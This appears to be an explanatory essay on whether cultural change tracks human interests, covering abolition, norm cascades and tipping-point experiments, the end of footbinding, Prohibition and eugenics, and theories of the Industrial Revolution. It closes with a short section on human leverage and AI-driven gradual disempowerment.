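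Another reply to MacAskill is that industrial societies would have abandoned slavery anyway, since they need skilled and willing workers and can use machines for drudgery. Brown answers that slaves have often done skilled work, including much of the Roman Empire's administration, and that owners also wanted them as servants, as soldiers and for sex.

Evidence from the twentieth century, though only partial, shows that industry is compatible with forced labour on an enormous scale, even in countries where slavery had long been illegal. By MacAskill's figures, Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers, who at the peak made up a quarter of its workforce. Germany was one of the most advanced industrial countries, and its forced labourers built aircraft and rockets. Soviet forced labour peaked at six million people in 1946, or 8% of the working population.

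But neither regime shows that industrial slavery can last. Germany was desperate for workers during the war, and its forced labor system collapsed when the country was defeated. Stalin's successors released more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953, partly because the camps were inefficient. Both governments also forced prisoners or conquered foreigners to work, whereas planters had bought slaves and owned their children. Legal slavery could probably have lasted decades longer without the British movement, but it is much less certain that it would have survived until today.

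### Forced labour today

Abolishing slavery in law did not end forced labour. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, by the human rights group Walk Free, the International Labour Organization and the International Organization for Migration, puts the number of people in modern slavery in 2021 at 49.6 million, or about 6 in every 1,000. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The forced labourers included 6.3 million people in commercial sexual exploitation and 3.9 million whose governments made them work. *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby, 2026) still uses the figure of around 50 million.

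The estimate shows that tens of millions of people still can't leave their work or their marriages, even though almost every country now gives them the legal right to. But it doesn't show that slavery is as common as it was in 1800, because "modern slavery" covers much more than the ownership of people, and nobody counted forced marriages or debt bondage in 1800. It is also misleading to compare the 49.6 million people in modern slavery at one time with the 12.5 million whom traders shipped across the Atlantic over three and a half centuries.

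The total is about 10 million higher than the estimate five years earlier, but Westerby attributes the rise partly to better detection. The figures are also uncertain. IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* relies mainly on 68 national surveys of forced labour and 75 of forced marriage, along with records of trafficking cases, so the researchers had to estimate the numbers for many countries. Household surveys can also easily miss people whose employers lock them up.

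### Whose interests did abolition follow?

If Eric Williams had been right, abolition would have tracked the interests of British capitalists. Slaves would have gained only as a by-product, and they might have lost their freedom again if sugar profits had risen.

The revolution in Saint-Domingue is the clearest case of abolition tracking slaves' interests. Slaves fought because slavery was terrible for them, and would have had less reason to fight otherwise. This fits Cohen's claim that the injuries of slavery helped end it. But most slave revolts failed, so slaves' interests usually had little effect on whether slavery survived.

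The British campaign tracked slaves' interests less directly. Pamphlets about cruelty helped campaigners collect hundreds of thousands of signatures, which would have been harder if slaves had been living well. Yet slaves had suffered just as badly in earlier centuries, when hardly any free people organised to help them. The campaign benefited slaves, but its timing depended largely on what other people needed. In Brown's account, it grew when opposing slavery also helped Quakers to define their community, Britons to feel superior to Americans, and politicians to look responsive.

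If industrial economies would have ended slavery anyway, abolition depended less on luck. But it would then have tracked slaves' interests only to the extent that free workers were more useful than forced ones.

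## How do dissenting minorities change a society's norms?

In Brown's view, the British abolition movement was unlikely to start but likely to succeed once it existed. The same may be true of other reforms. A norm can look secure for centuries and then collapse within a generation after a small group publicly rejects it. Social scientists explain this by noting that people's willingness to dissent depends on how many others already do.

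### Private doubt and public conformity

People often publicly support what they privately dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he assumes that people care about both their reputation and their integrity when they take a public position. Suppose a man thinks duelling is wrong and would gain 10 points of self-respect by saying so. If nobody else objects, he would lose 30 points of reputation by speaking up, but that loss shrinks steadily to zero as the share of objectors rises to half the town. He will speak up once a third of the town has, because the loss will then have fallen to 10 points.

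If many people wait like this, an unpopular norm or government can look stable until shortly before it falls. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. After the revolution, people could speak freely about grievances they had hidden, which made the revolution look inevitable. Kuran's later *Now out of Never* gives a similar explanation for the revolutions in eastern Europe in 1989.

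Surprise alone is weak evidence for this theory, because a revolution would also surprise everyone if people had quickly changed their minds. Better evidence comes from comparing what people do in private and in public. Shortly before the 2016 American election, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked people in strongly Republican states whether they would approve a donation to an anti-immigration group. Of those who thought their answer was anonymous, 54% approved, compared with 34% of those who thought it might become known. Among people who were first told that Donald Trump would probably win their state, about half approved either way. Many people had been hiding their views, and news about what others thought made them more open. The norm that weakened here had restrained hostility to outsiders, so the same process can reduce moral inclusion.

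The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a rapid shift in norms a norm cascade. It begins with moral entrepreneurs, people who campaign to change what their society regards as right and who accept the risks of dissenting early. Each person who joins them makes dissent a little safer for the next, and eventually people who keep the old norm may face disapproval instead. Sunstein adds that cascades sometimes reveal opinions people had hidden, but sometimes people adopt a new opinion because everyone around them seems to hold it.

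The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe a similar process among governments. In the first stage, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt a norm. In the second, other states copy them, often to look respectable. In the third, people take the norm for granted. By one count, only 20 states gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. All 20 did so under strong pressure from suffrage movements at home. About 48 more followed over the next twenty years, some without such pressure.

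### How one person can change the outcome

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

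Now change the single threshold of 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. To express this generally, let F(x) be the number of people whose thresholds are x or lower:

number taking part next = F(number taking part now)

The riot grows in the first crowd, where F(1) is 2, and stops in the second, where F(1) is 1. A newspaper would probably call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of their 100 members are the same. Granovetter concludes that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

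The result also holds when thresholds are not evenly spaced. Granovetter considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Only about 4 people riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 12.5.

Real people are less predictable, so small gaps matter less. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each simulated person occasionally join too early or too late. Someone with a threshold of 2 might then join a lone rioter and close the gap. With a little randomness, the outcome depended much less on whether one threshold was missing. But Macy and Evtushenko agree that a group can get stuck far from what its members want. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, they are all very eager to act, but without random behaviour nobody will go first.

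Two societies with nearly the same values could therefore end up with very different norms, with one abandoning a cruel custom while the other still practises it. The lack of open dissent in the second society wouldn't show that its people were content with the custom.

### Testing the tipping point

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants in random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

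In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of members, and on average only 6% of the other participants had adopted the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the result from failure to success.

The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but weak evidence about how large a minority needs to be outside the laboratory, because participants had no strong feelings about what to call a stranger in a picture and no powerful person gained from the old name. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates of the required minority from 3.5% to 40%. In the model in *Group interactions modulate critical mass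 dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), a very small minority can succeed if people seldom change their views.

The content of the norm may also matter. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a similar naming experiment with groups of AI language models. Committed minorities had to be larger to overturn names that the models already tended to prefer. For one model, this preference was so strong that groups abandoned the less preferred name without any committed minority.

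Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, tested what happens when a norm becomes bad for the people who follow it. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 small societies, in which people repeatedly chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one they began to earn more from green, and they all knew that this was happening. Anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was largest for those who broke with the majority first. If b is the benefit of changing and p is the maximum penalty, the share of people who must switch before the rest will follow is:

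tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b ÷ p)

If b is 1, the threshold is 40% when p is 5 and 30% when p is 2.5. The researchers predicted that societies would change if the threshold was below about 35% and would not change if it was higher, which was correct for 96% of the societies. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high and kept the harmful norm.

This result seriously challenges the idea that culture automatically tracks human interests. The participants knew that most people would be better off with green, so even complete honesty about preferences may not be enough to change a bad norm. Delay can also keep a bad norm in place. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to keep an unpopular norm when there was a delay between supporting a change and getting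 it.

### How footbinding ended

For centuries, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' toes under the foot and wrapped the foot tightly to keep it about four inches long. This caused years of pain and sometimes gangrene, and by one estimate about 10% of girls died. Mackie explains in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that parents who disliked the custom still followed it because their daughters might not find husbands otherwise. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 under severe penalties, but the ban failed completely. Well-known scholars condemned the custom throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect.

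In 1874 Christian missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The idea came from the American temperance movement, whose members pledged not to drink. The promise about sons was crucial because it gave unbound daughters someone to marry.

Mackie uses a diagram to explain why this worked. The table illustrates it with invented numbers for a village of 100 families. Each value is how well a family does from a choice, given how many other families have chosen natural feet.

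| Other families choosing natural feet | Value of binding | Value of natural feet | Value of natural feet after a publicity campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 34 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| 99 | 20 | 59 | 69 |

A family that gives up foot-binding alone loses 20 points. If 25 others join it, the family does as well as it did when everyone bound. But it could still gain 5 points by breaking its pledge, so the pledge had to be public to make breaking it a disgrace. Without a campaign, about 34 families must change before the rest want to follow. If reformers convince people that natural feet are healthier and more respectable, only about 17 must change, and the families who have already pledged are enough for the rest of the village to follow.

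The reformers also appealed to national honour, telling people that no other country bound women's feet and that foreigners ridiculed China for it. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives this motive more weight than Mackie does. He points out that educated Chinese had long known the arguments against footbinding. What changed was that they began to see their country as foreigners saw it, especially after it lost a war to Japan in 1895. The two explanations are compatible, since shame gave the elite a reason to campaign and pledges made it safe for ordinary parents to stop.

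An Anti-Footbinding Society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members, and China's new republic banned footbinding in 1912. According to Big Think's *How to Change Society*, in one group of rural families south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none born after 1919 did.

The speed of this change suggests a cascade, but economic change may have helped. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly village women and argued that footbinding had kept girls sitting at home spinning and weaving. On this view, parents lost a reason to bind when factory cloth replaced homemade cloth. A fall in the value of binding would have lowered the tipping point, so this explanation doesn't rule out Mackie's.

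Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end female genital cutting in Africa. Villages in Senegal that didn't know of his theory soon made such pledges, and neighbouring villages copied them. But the economist Charles Efferson and colleagues studied 45 communities in Sudan and found that in many of them, some families cut their daughters and others didn't. If marriage prospects forced everyone to conform, nearly all families in a community should have made the same choice. Mackie's theory probably fits some places much better than others.

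### Prohibition and eugenics

The temperance movement that inspired the footbinding pledge went on to ban alcohol across the United States. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League won bans in one county and state after another. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in December 1917, and enough states ratified it within thirteen months. Many politicians voted for Prohibition while drinking in private, so its support was weaker than it looked. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the senator who had sponsored the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

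Eugenicists also began as a small group of campaigners. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and Harry Laughlin, who ran a eugenics office in New York, wrote a model law for other states. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could sterilise a young woman named Carrie Buck. More than 30 states eventually passed such laws, under which doctors sterilised over 60,000 people. Denmark and Sweden adopted similar laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under its 1933 law. Eugenicists seem to have succeeded more by persuading people than by revealing hidden support, since few people had secretly wanted sterilisation laws beforehand. But each respected supporter and each new law made the next easier to defend, as in other norm cascades.

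Temperance campaigners were not obviously less sincere than abolitionists or suffragists. Many were also suffragists, and they had good reason to worry about men who drank their wages and beat their wives. A minority's commitment and skill are therefore weak evidence that its cause will benefit people.

### Did good causes have an advantage?

If good causes win more often, it may be because true beliefs are easier to defend. But this advantage took a long time to work against eugenics. In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett, who favoured eugenics, calculated that if "feeble-mindedness" came from a single recessive gene, sterilising everyone with the condition would take more than 8,000 years to reduce it from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The Supreme Court still approved sterilisation ten years later.

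Some causes may also spread because they appeal to interests people share everywhere. Sikkink and the political scientist Margaret Keck argue that campaigns spread most easily across cultures if they oppose bodily harm to vulnerable people or demand legal equality. This could explain why votes for women spread around the world while Prohibition did not, although many of the same people campaigned for both. But compulsory sterilisation spread to many countries even though it harmed the bodies of vulnerable people.

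Societies correct a mistaken reform sooner when the people it harms have political power. National Prohibition lasted less than fourteen years because millions of the people it affected could vote. Sterilisation laws remained in use into the 1970s in Sweden and some American states. Many of their victims were poor or lived in institutions, and few politicians had to listen to them. Women who had won the vote could use it to defend their gains, so a reform that gives its beneficiaries power is harder to undo than one that takes power away from its opponents.

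Correction can favour good norms even if good and bad campaigns are equally skilful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society with a harmful norm has a 20% chance of replacing it with a helpful one each decade, and a society with the helpful norm has a 5% chance of going back. In the long run:

share of time with the helpful norm = 20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80%

If people harmed by the norm can no longer object and the first chance falls to 5%, the share falls to 50%. If censorship instead halves both chances, the share stays at 80%, but a harmful norm lasts about a century on average rather than fifty years.

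### When dissenters are few, protected or silenced

This kind of tracking depends on a small number of unusual people. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, the first to switch tended to be more willing to take risks and to have a stronger dislike of conformity. A society with few such people could keep a norm that nearly everyone wanted to abandon. Dissenters can also support each other, as Quaker abolitionists did, but only after they have found each other.

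Protecting dissent can speed up change, and it also affects which norms people adopt. In the formula from the same experiment, a lower penalty makes it easier to adopt a norm that benefits people (b above zero) and harder to adopt one that harms them (b below zero). If b is −1, cutting the penalty from 5 to 2.5 raises the tipping threshold from 60% to 70%. What people want then has more influence on norms relative to their fear of the penalty. But b includes only the interests of people whose choices help to make up the norm. It would leave out Carrie Buck's interests, because she could not have weakened support for sterilisation by refusing to conform.

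Silencing dissent breaks this connection and hides the damage, because rulers and citizens can no longer tell whether people accept a norm or are afraid to oppose it. A successful cascade can itself lead to silence. Kuran notes that revolutionary governments regularly repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests the new leaders remember how quickly the old government's support collapsed and fear that a movement against them would grow just as fast.

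## Did changed ideas about commerce and innovation make societies rich?

World income per person has risen about fourteenfold since 1820, and about thirtyfold in the richest countries. The economic historians Deirdre McCloskey and Joel Mokyr think this happened because people changed what they admired and believed. If they are right, a change in values produced one of the largest welfare gains on record, so cultural change can benefit people greatly. But this change may have happened only once and by luck, in which case it gives little reason to think cultures usually develop in ways that serve people's interests.

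Economists are far from agreeing. Gregory Clark, in *Review Essay* (2018), calls the timing, location and cause of the Industrial Revolution "unsolved puzzles".

### Respect for people who trade and invent

According to McCloskey's *Liberty and Dignity Explain the Modern World* (2011), for most of European history people could win honour only as soldiers or priests. She quotes a jailer in the 1200s who asked a rich prisoner how anyone could have lived in such opulence without sin. The Dutch around 1600 and the English around 1700 began to respect people who bought, sold and invented things for a living.

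McCloskey's *Liberalism Caused the Great Enrichment* (2024) gives the fuller chain of causes. Radical Protestants such as the Quakers ran their churches without bishops, and the Dutch threw off Spanish rule, so some ordinary people learned to manage without masters. Eighteenth-century writers turned this experience into liberalism, by which she means equal permission for everyone to "have a go". Governments then slowly removed legal barriers, and people who would once have stayed in their place tried out new ideas. They also combined ideas, such as by putting steam engines on the rails that miners already used underground.

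Much of her case consists of ruling out other causes, which she argues were either too small or too common in other times and places.

| Proposed cause | McCloskey's objection |
|---|---|
| Saving and investment | China and Rome invested heavily in canals and roads, and returns fall quickly without new ideas to invest in |
| Coal | The free American states made iron with charcoal and still grew fast |
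| Overseas empire | Portugal had one |
| Science | Italy had it too |
| Secure property | Ancient Rome protected property well |
| Railways | They added only about 2.5% to American income |

The figure for railways comes from a simplified version of a calculation by the economic historian Robert Fogel. In 1890, transport made up about 10% of the American economy, railways carried about half of it, and they had cut costs on their routes by about half:

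gain in national income = 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%

The country would have needed about 138 inventions as valuable as the railway to become thirty times richer. This is a good argument against crediting any one invention, but a weaker one against crediting causes that affect many inventions at once, such as cheap fuel or good patent law. Income that grows by 1.5% a year multiplies thirtyfold in about 230 years, so a cause that raised the growth rate only slightly could have been enough.

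Ruling out causes one at a time also assumes that they worked separately. McCloskey compares long-standing causes such as property law to the oxygen in a burning barn, and liberalism to a cigarette dropped in the straw. It is reasonable to blame the cigarette, but it would have gone out in a wet barn. As a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books notes, she accepts that science, property rights and Europe's geography played some part. She never measures how much liberalism added, so she doesn't put it through the test she uses to rule out other causes.

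Another difficulty is that English inventors had built the main cotton-spinning machines by 1780, decades before Britain gave Catholics most civil rights (1829), freed its slaves (from 1833) and opened its market to foreign grain (1846). McCloskey replies that the thing to explain is why growth continued, not why the early machines appeared. British income per person rose only about 60% between 1750 and 1850, and similar booms in societies such as Song China had faded.

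### A belief in useful knowledge

Mokyr focuses on why growth continued. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded him half of the 2025 economics Nobel for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress".

*Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, summarises Mokyr's distinction between two kinds of useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for making it work. Around 1810, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert showed that food keeps for months in sealed, heated jars, but nobody knew why until Louis Pasteur studied microbes half a century later. A cook who has only the recipe can improve it only by trial and error. Once people understood the cause, they could work out the right temperatures and apply the method to milk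 and surgical instruments. Mokyr thinks earlier booms faded because people had recipes without explanations.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he asks why Europeans began to look for both kinds of knowledge together. *Culture and institutions* (Hodgson, 2021) describes the book's argument as a theory of cultural evolution in which "cultural entrepreneurs" deliberately try to change what others believe. Francis Bacon persuaded scholars that experiments could improve human life and that studying nature honoured God. Isaac Newton's success then gave science great prestige. Scholars across Europe exchanged and criticised one another's work by letter, in a network they called the Republic of Letters.

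Political division protected this network. When Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher, lost his post in 1681, he moved to Rotterdam, where he soon edited a journal read across Europe. Mokyr calls this a competitive market for ideas, since no ruler could silence a thinker everywhere. China had printed books centuries before Europe, but its scholars lived under a single state whose bureaucracy discouraged open debate.

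In his lecture *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr argues that Britain led because its engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights were better than any others and could turn inventors' plans into working machines. McCloskey, in a review reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), answers that a country gets such an engineering elite only if the mass of its people is bold enough to try. She also credits an early form of liberalism with encouraging the Republic of Letters, so the two theories overlap, but she gives the decisive role to shopkeepers and workers, while Mokyr gives it to scholars and skilled craftsmen.

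Hodgson mainly objects that Mokyr relies too much on a few extraordinary people. He argues that if growth needed only a thinker like Francis Bacon, one could have appeared in ancient Athens or in eleventh-century China, which had movable type. Hodgson thinks wars and upheavals made people receptive to new ideas, and that law, finance and scientific organisations had to develop before those ideas could have much effect.

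### Wages, coal and colonies

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), the economist Robert Allen argues that prices explain the same inventions. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that replaced workers with fuel and equipment were profitable in Britain before they were profitable anywhere else. He calculated that buying a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, would have returned 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. On his account, French inventors could have been just as clever and widely admired, but they had less to gain. British engineers kept improving the machines until they were profitable in low-wage countries too.

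The calculation depends on what spinners earned. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' pay and found that most earned much less than Allen had assumed. If they are right, the jenny saved its owner less money, and high wages do not explain why people wanted it.

Kenneth Pomeranz's *The Great Divergence* (2000) compares England with the Yangzi Delta, the richest part of China. He argues that the two regions had similar living standards and markets until the late eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. In his account, England escaped this shortage because it had coal near its industries and colonies across the Atlantic. By his estimates, British coal in 1815 gave as much heat as 15 million acres of woodland, and replacing the cotton Britain imported in 1830 with wool would have taken 23 million acres of pasture.

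If Pomeranz is right, culture had little to do with England's lead, and people in the Americas suffered much of the harm involved. But later estimates suggest that the Yangzi Delta had already fallen behind by the early eighteenth century, before coal or American cotton could have made much difference. Coal and cotton also better explain why British industry kept growing than why people built steam engines in the first place.

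In Cato Unbound's *Don't Dismiss Materialist Explanation* (2010), the science writer Matt Ridley argues instead that trade has always caused innovation, because it lets people specialise and brings more of them into contact. When rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia, its people lost technologies. His account explains booms and reversals, but trade is ancient, so he still needs to explain why the eighteenth-century boom lasted.

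### Parliament, property and slavery

The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast stressed institutions. After the revolution of 1688, the English king could no longer tax or seize property without Parliament. Lenders trusted the government more and lent it more, and its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson extend the argument in *Why Nations Fail* (2012). They think growth lasts under "inclusive" institutions, which protect ordinary people's property and let newcomers compete, but not under "extractive" ones, which let a narrow elite take what others produce. In their account, Atlantic trade enriched English merchants, who then had the power to restrain the king.

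Clark found that returns on private capital in England barely changed after 1688, which suggests that property was already fairly safe. The cotton machines also came about eighty years after 1688. But the dispute between institutions and ideas is partly about how far back to trace the causes. People who respect merchants are more likely to pass laws that protect them, and this protection can help merchants win more respect. Mokyr accepts both influences, while McCloskey treats institutions as only an intermediate cause.

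Eric Williams, whose explanation of abolition came up earlier, also argued that profits from slavery helped pay for British industry. The economic historian Barbara Solow pointed out that slave-trade profits in 1770 equalled only about half a percent of national income but 39% of investment in commerce and industry. These profits would have mattered a great deal if slave traders had put most of their money into industry, but nobody can show that they did.

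Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth used weather at sea as a better test of whether slavery helped Britain industrialise. Bad weather lengthened some slave voyages, more captives died, and the traders who lost money were more likely to leave the business. The weather off Africa could hardly have affected factories in Britain in any other way, so the researchers could compare the home districts of traders who met bad weather with those of traders who didn't. Districts with more slave wealth became more industrial, and they estimate that this wealth raised Britain's national income by about 3.5%. Slavery therefore sped up British industrialisation, but most of the later growth must have had other causes.

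### Measuring a belief in progress

Mokyr's evidence comes mainly from the writings of famous thinkers, who may not have been typical. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) tested his theory on 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

A computer program first sorted the vocabulary into 60 topics by finding words that often appear in the same book. From these the researchers built three categories, which they called science, religion and political economy, and worked out how much of each a book contained. They then gave every book a progress score:

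progress score = number of progress words ÷ total number of words

The progress words included "improvement", "advance", "rise" and "betterment". Each book also received an industrial score based on how often it used terms from the indexes of a Victorian machinery handbook. The most common entry in those indexes was "crane".

The languages of science and religion began to separate in the middle of the eighteenth century. Books that mixed science with political economy used more words about progress during the Enlightenment, and books about industry did so from the eighteenth century. A draft of the analysis found no such rise in works of pure science. This fits Mokyr's view that the important change reached practical people. Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids* (1735), which covers pumps and siphons, scored highly on both industry and progress. Its title page describes it as clear enough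 for "the Unlearned".

The dates are somewhat uncertain, despite the large number of books. Almelhem and colleagues' January 2024 draft, which used 173,031 works, placed both the separation of science from religion and the change in industrial books in the seventeenth century. The published version places them in the eighteenth, much closer to the first factories, so it is harder to tell whether the new language influenced the factories or the factories influenced the language.

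Counting words is also a crude way to measure belief. An "advance" can be a loan and a "rise" can be a rise in prices, which would inflate the scores of books about trade. The researchers checked whether they were just measuring cheerfulness, and a separate list of optimistic words gave nearly the opposite pattern. But all the books came from England. If French books changed in the same way at the same time, a belief in progress would not explain why Britain industrialised first.

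### Which places industrialised?

Comparing places within one country is another way to test the theories. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer counted subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work, in French cities. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after 1750 but not before, while literacy rates did not predict growth. This suggests that access to advanced knowledge mattered more than basic schooling. But ambitious manufacturers may have both bought the *Encyclopédie* and moved to cities where they expected business to be good.

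Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared the 41 counties of England. They measured industrialisation by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. They measured earlier skills by using the 1851 census to count, by county of birth, men aged 60 or over who had been mechanics or toolmakers, most of whom would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. Mechanical skill, low wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the differences in industrialisation between counties. A 1% higher wage went with about 6% less textile employment, and a 1% larger supply of skilled men with about 2% more.

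Skilled men might have trained where mills were already opening, so Kelly and colleagues used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before the mills, to predict how many skilled men a county would later have. The results hardly changed. Watchmakers were useful because the new machines depended on finely cut gears. A 1799 insurance contract described a mill's machinery, valued at £950, as "clockmaker's work".

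These results pose a problem for Allen's argument, because industry grew where labour was cheap. Literacy, local banks and nearness to coal explained little or nothing about where it grew. But Allen claims that British wages were high compared with French or Indian ones, which a comparison of Lancashire with Sussex can't test. Kelly and colleagues also think coal mattered indirectly, as a cheap source of heat that had supported English metalworkers for centuries.

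For the same reason, the county study can't test McCloskey's theory. People in Lancashire and Sussex lived under the same Parliament and read many of the same books, so national attitudes could have been essential to industrialisation and still explain none of the difference between the two counties.

### Did ideas cause growth, or growth change ideas?

None of these studies separates the two. The watchmaking fees help show that skill led to industry, and the weather at sea that slave wealth did, but neither skill nor wealth is a belief about progress or merchants. The analysis of English books shows only which words became more common and when, and its regressions describe correlations, as the researchers say.

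Growth could easily have changed ideas. The Dutch were already rich from trade when the English began to admire and copy them, and wealthy merchants could pay for flattering books. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who studied English economic tracts from 1550 to 1720, found that as trade expanded, writers increasingly justified trading privileges as serving "the good of the nation". Some of the new praise for commerce was therefore lobbying by merchants.

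McCloskey can answer that merchants had been rich in many places without winning respect, as the jailer's remark suggests. Wealth alone was not enough to change attitudes, but it could still have helped in England, along with Protestantism, printing and a strong Parliament. Most plausibly, ideas and growth reinforced each other, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. Better evidence would come from an event that changed attitudes to commerce in some towns but not others, for reasons unconnected with trade.

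### A lucky start that others could copy

McCloskey believes that liberalism arose by accident. If the Spanish Armada had landed its army in 1588, England might have become Catholic again and the Dutch revolt might have failed. In Cato Unbound's *I Too Was Once a Materialist* (2010), she writes that no sensible person in 1492 or 1649 would have bet on England to make the modern world. Historians can't check this by looking for a second industrial revolution because the first one, like abolition, spread before another had much time to start.

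Even if the new values arose by accident, their spread could still have tracked human interests, depending on why people adopted and kept them. If a village drained its marsh by mistake and its children became healthier, neighbours who copied it for that reason would be following their own interests.

The new values can't have spread at first by making people rich. Bacon died in 1626 and Newton published the Principia in 1687, more than a century before living standards rose much for most people. Scholars adopted Bacon's programme because it was persuasive and Newton's because he was brilliant and famous. This is copying by prestige, which can spread useless ideas as easily as useful ones.

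After about 1800, people in other countries could see the effects of industry, and many ordinary people wanted a share of it. Workers moved to Manchester for better pay, even though the water there could kill them. But not everyone gained. Kelly and colleagues find that real wages rose sharply in the industrialising north of England and collapsed in the once prosperous south. American farmers' new machines needed twine to bind wheat, and landowners in Yucatán forced Maya and Yaqui labourers to harvest the fibre for it. McCloskey fairly blames the landowners' power rather than the machines, but the demand for twine made forced labour more profitable.

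Rulers often cared more about their rivals than about their subjects' poverty. Francis I of Austria resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution. Prussia ended serfdom and opened its trades to newcomers only after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, and Russia freed its serfs five years after losing the Crimean War. Peasants in both countries had been poor for centuries, so defeat explains the timing of these reforms better than poverty does. War had also helped British industry, because the navy bought instruments, anchors and cannon, which gave skilled metalworkers steady business.

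Military competition explains when many governments removed barriers, but not why people made such good use of their freedom. In China since 1978, both competition between states and people's own interests have mattered. That winter, eighteen farming families in the village of Xiaogang secretly agreed to divide their collective's land and keep whatever they grew beyond the state's quota. They did it because they were hungry, and their next harvest was far larger. Other villages copied them, which is a clear case of cultural evolution tracking human interests. Yet Chinese farmers had been hungry under collective farming for twenty years, and the practice became national policy only when leaders who wanted a stronger China allowed it.

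## Did people keep their gains because they were needed, and would AI change that?

Prussia and Russia freed their serfs after losing wars, when their rulers needed more from ordinary people. Some scholars explain much of the growth of rights and welfare in this way. They think people did well because economies, states and cultures could not run without their work, taxes, military service and participation, which gave them influence, or "human leverage". If so, AI that took over these roles could remove a major reason for governments and employers to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces human participation step by step, and they think it could happen without any AI system rebelling.

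People have leverage when they can withhold something valuable and bear the consequences, so being useful isn't enough. Planters needed their slaves, but slaves had little influence because owners could beat or sell anyone who stopped working.

### Soldiers and taxpayers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European states grew mainly by preparing for war. Rulers needed money and men, and their subjects resisted handing them over. Rulers who could not seize what they wanted had to bargain for it by granting assemblies, courts and eventually votes and pensions.

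Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways let rulers field much larger armies. Earlier armies fed themselves from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. In the paper's data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, armies grew sharply after 1859, when France first made heavy military use of railways, and shrank after about 1970, as precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. Once armies could take a tenth of the population, governments had to recruit from a broad range of classes.

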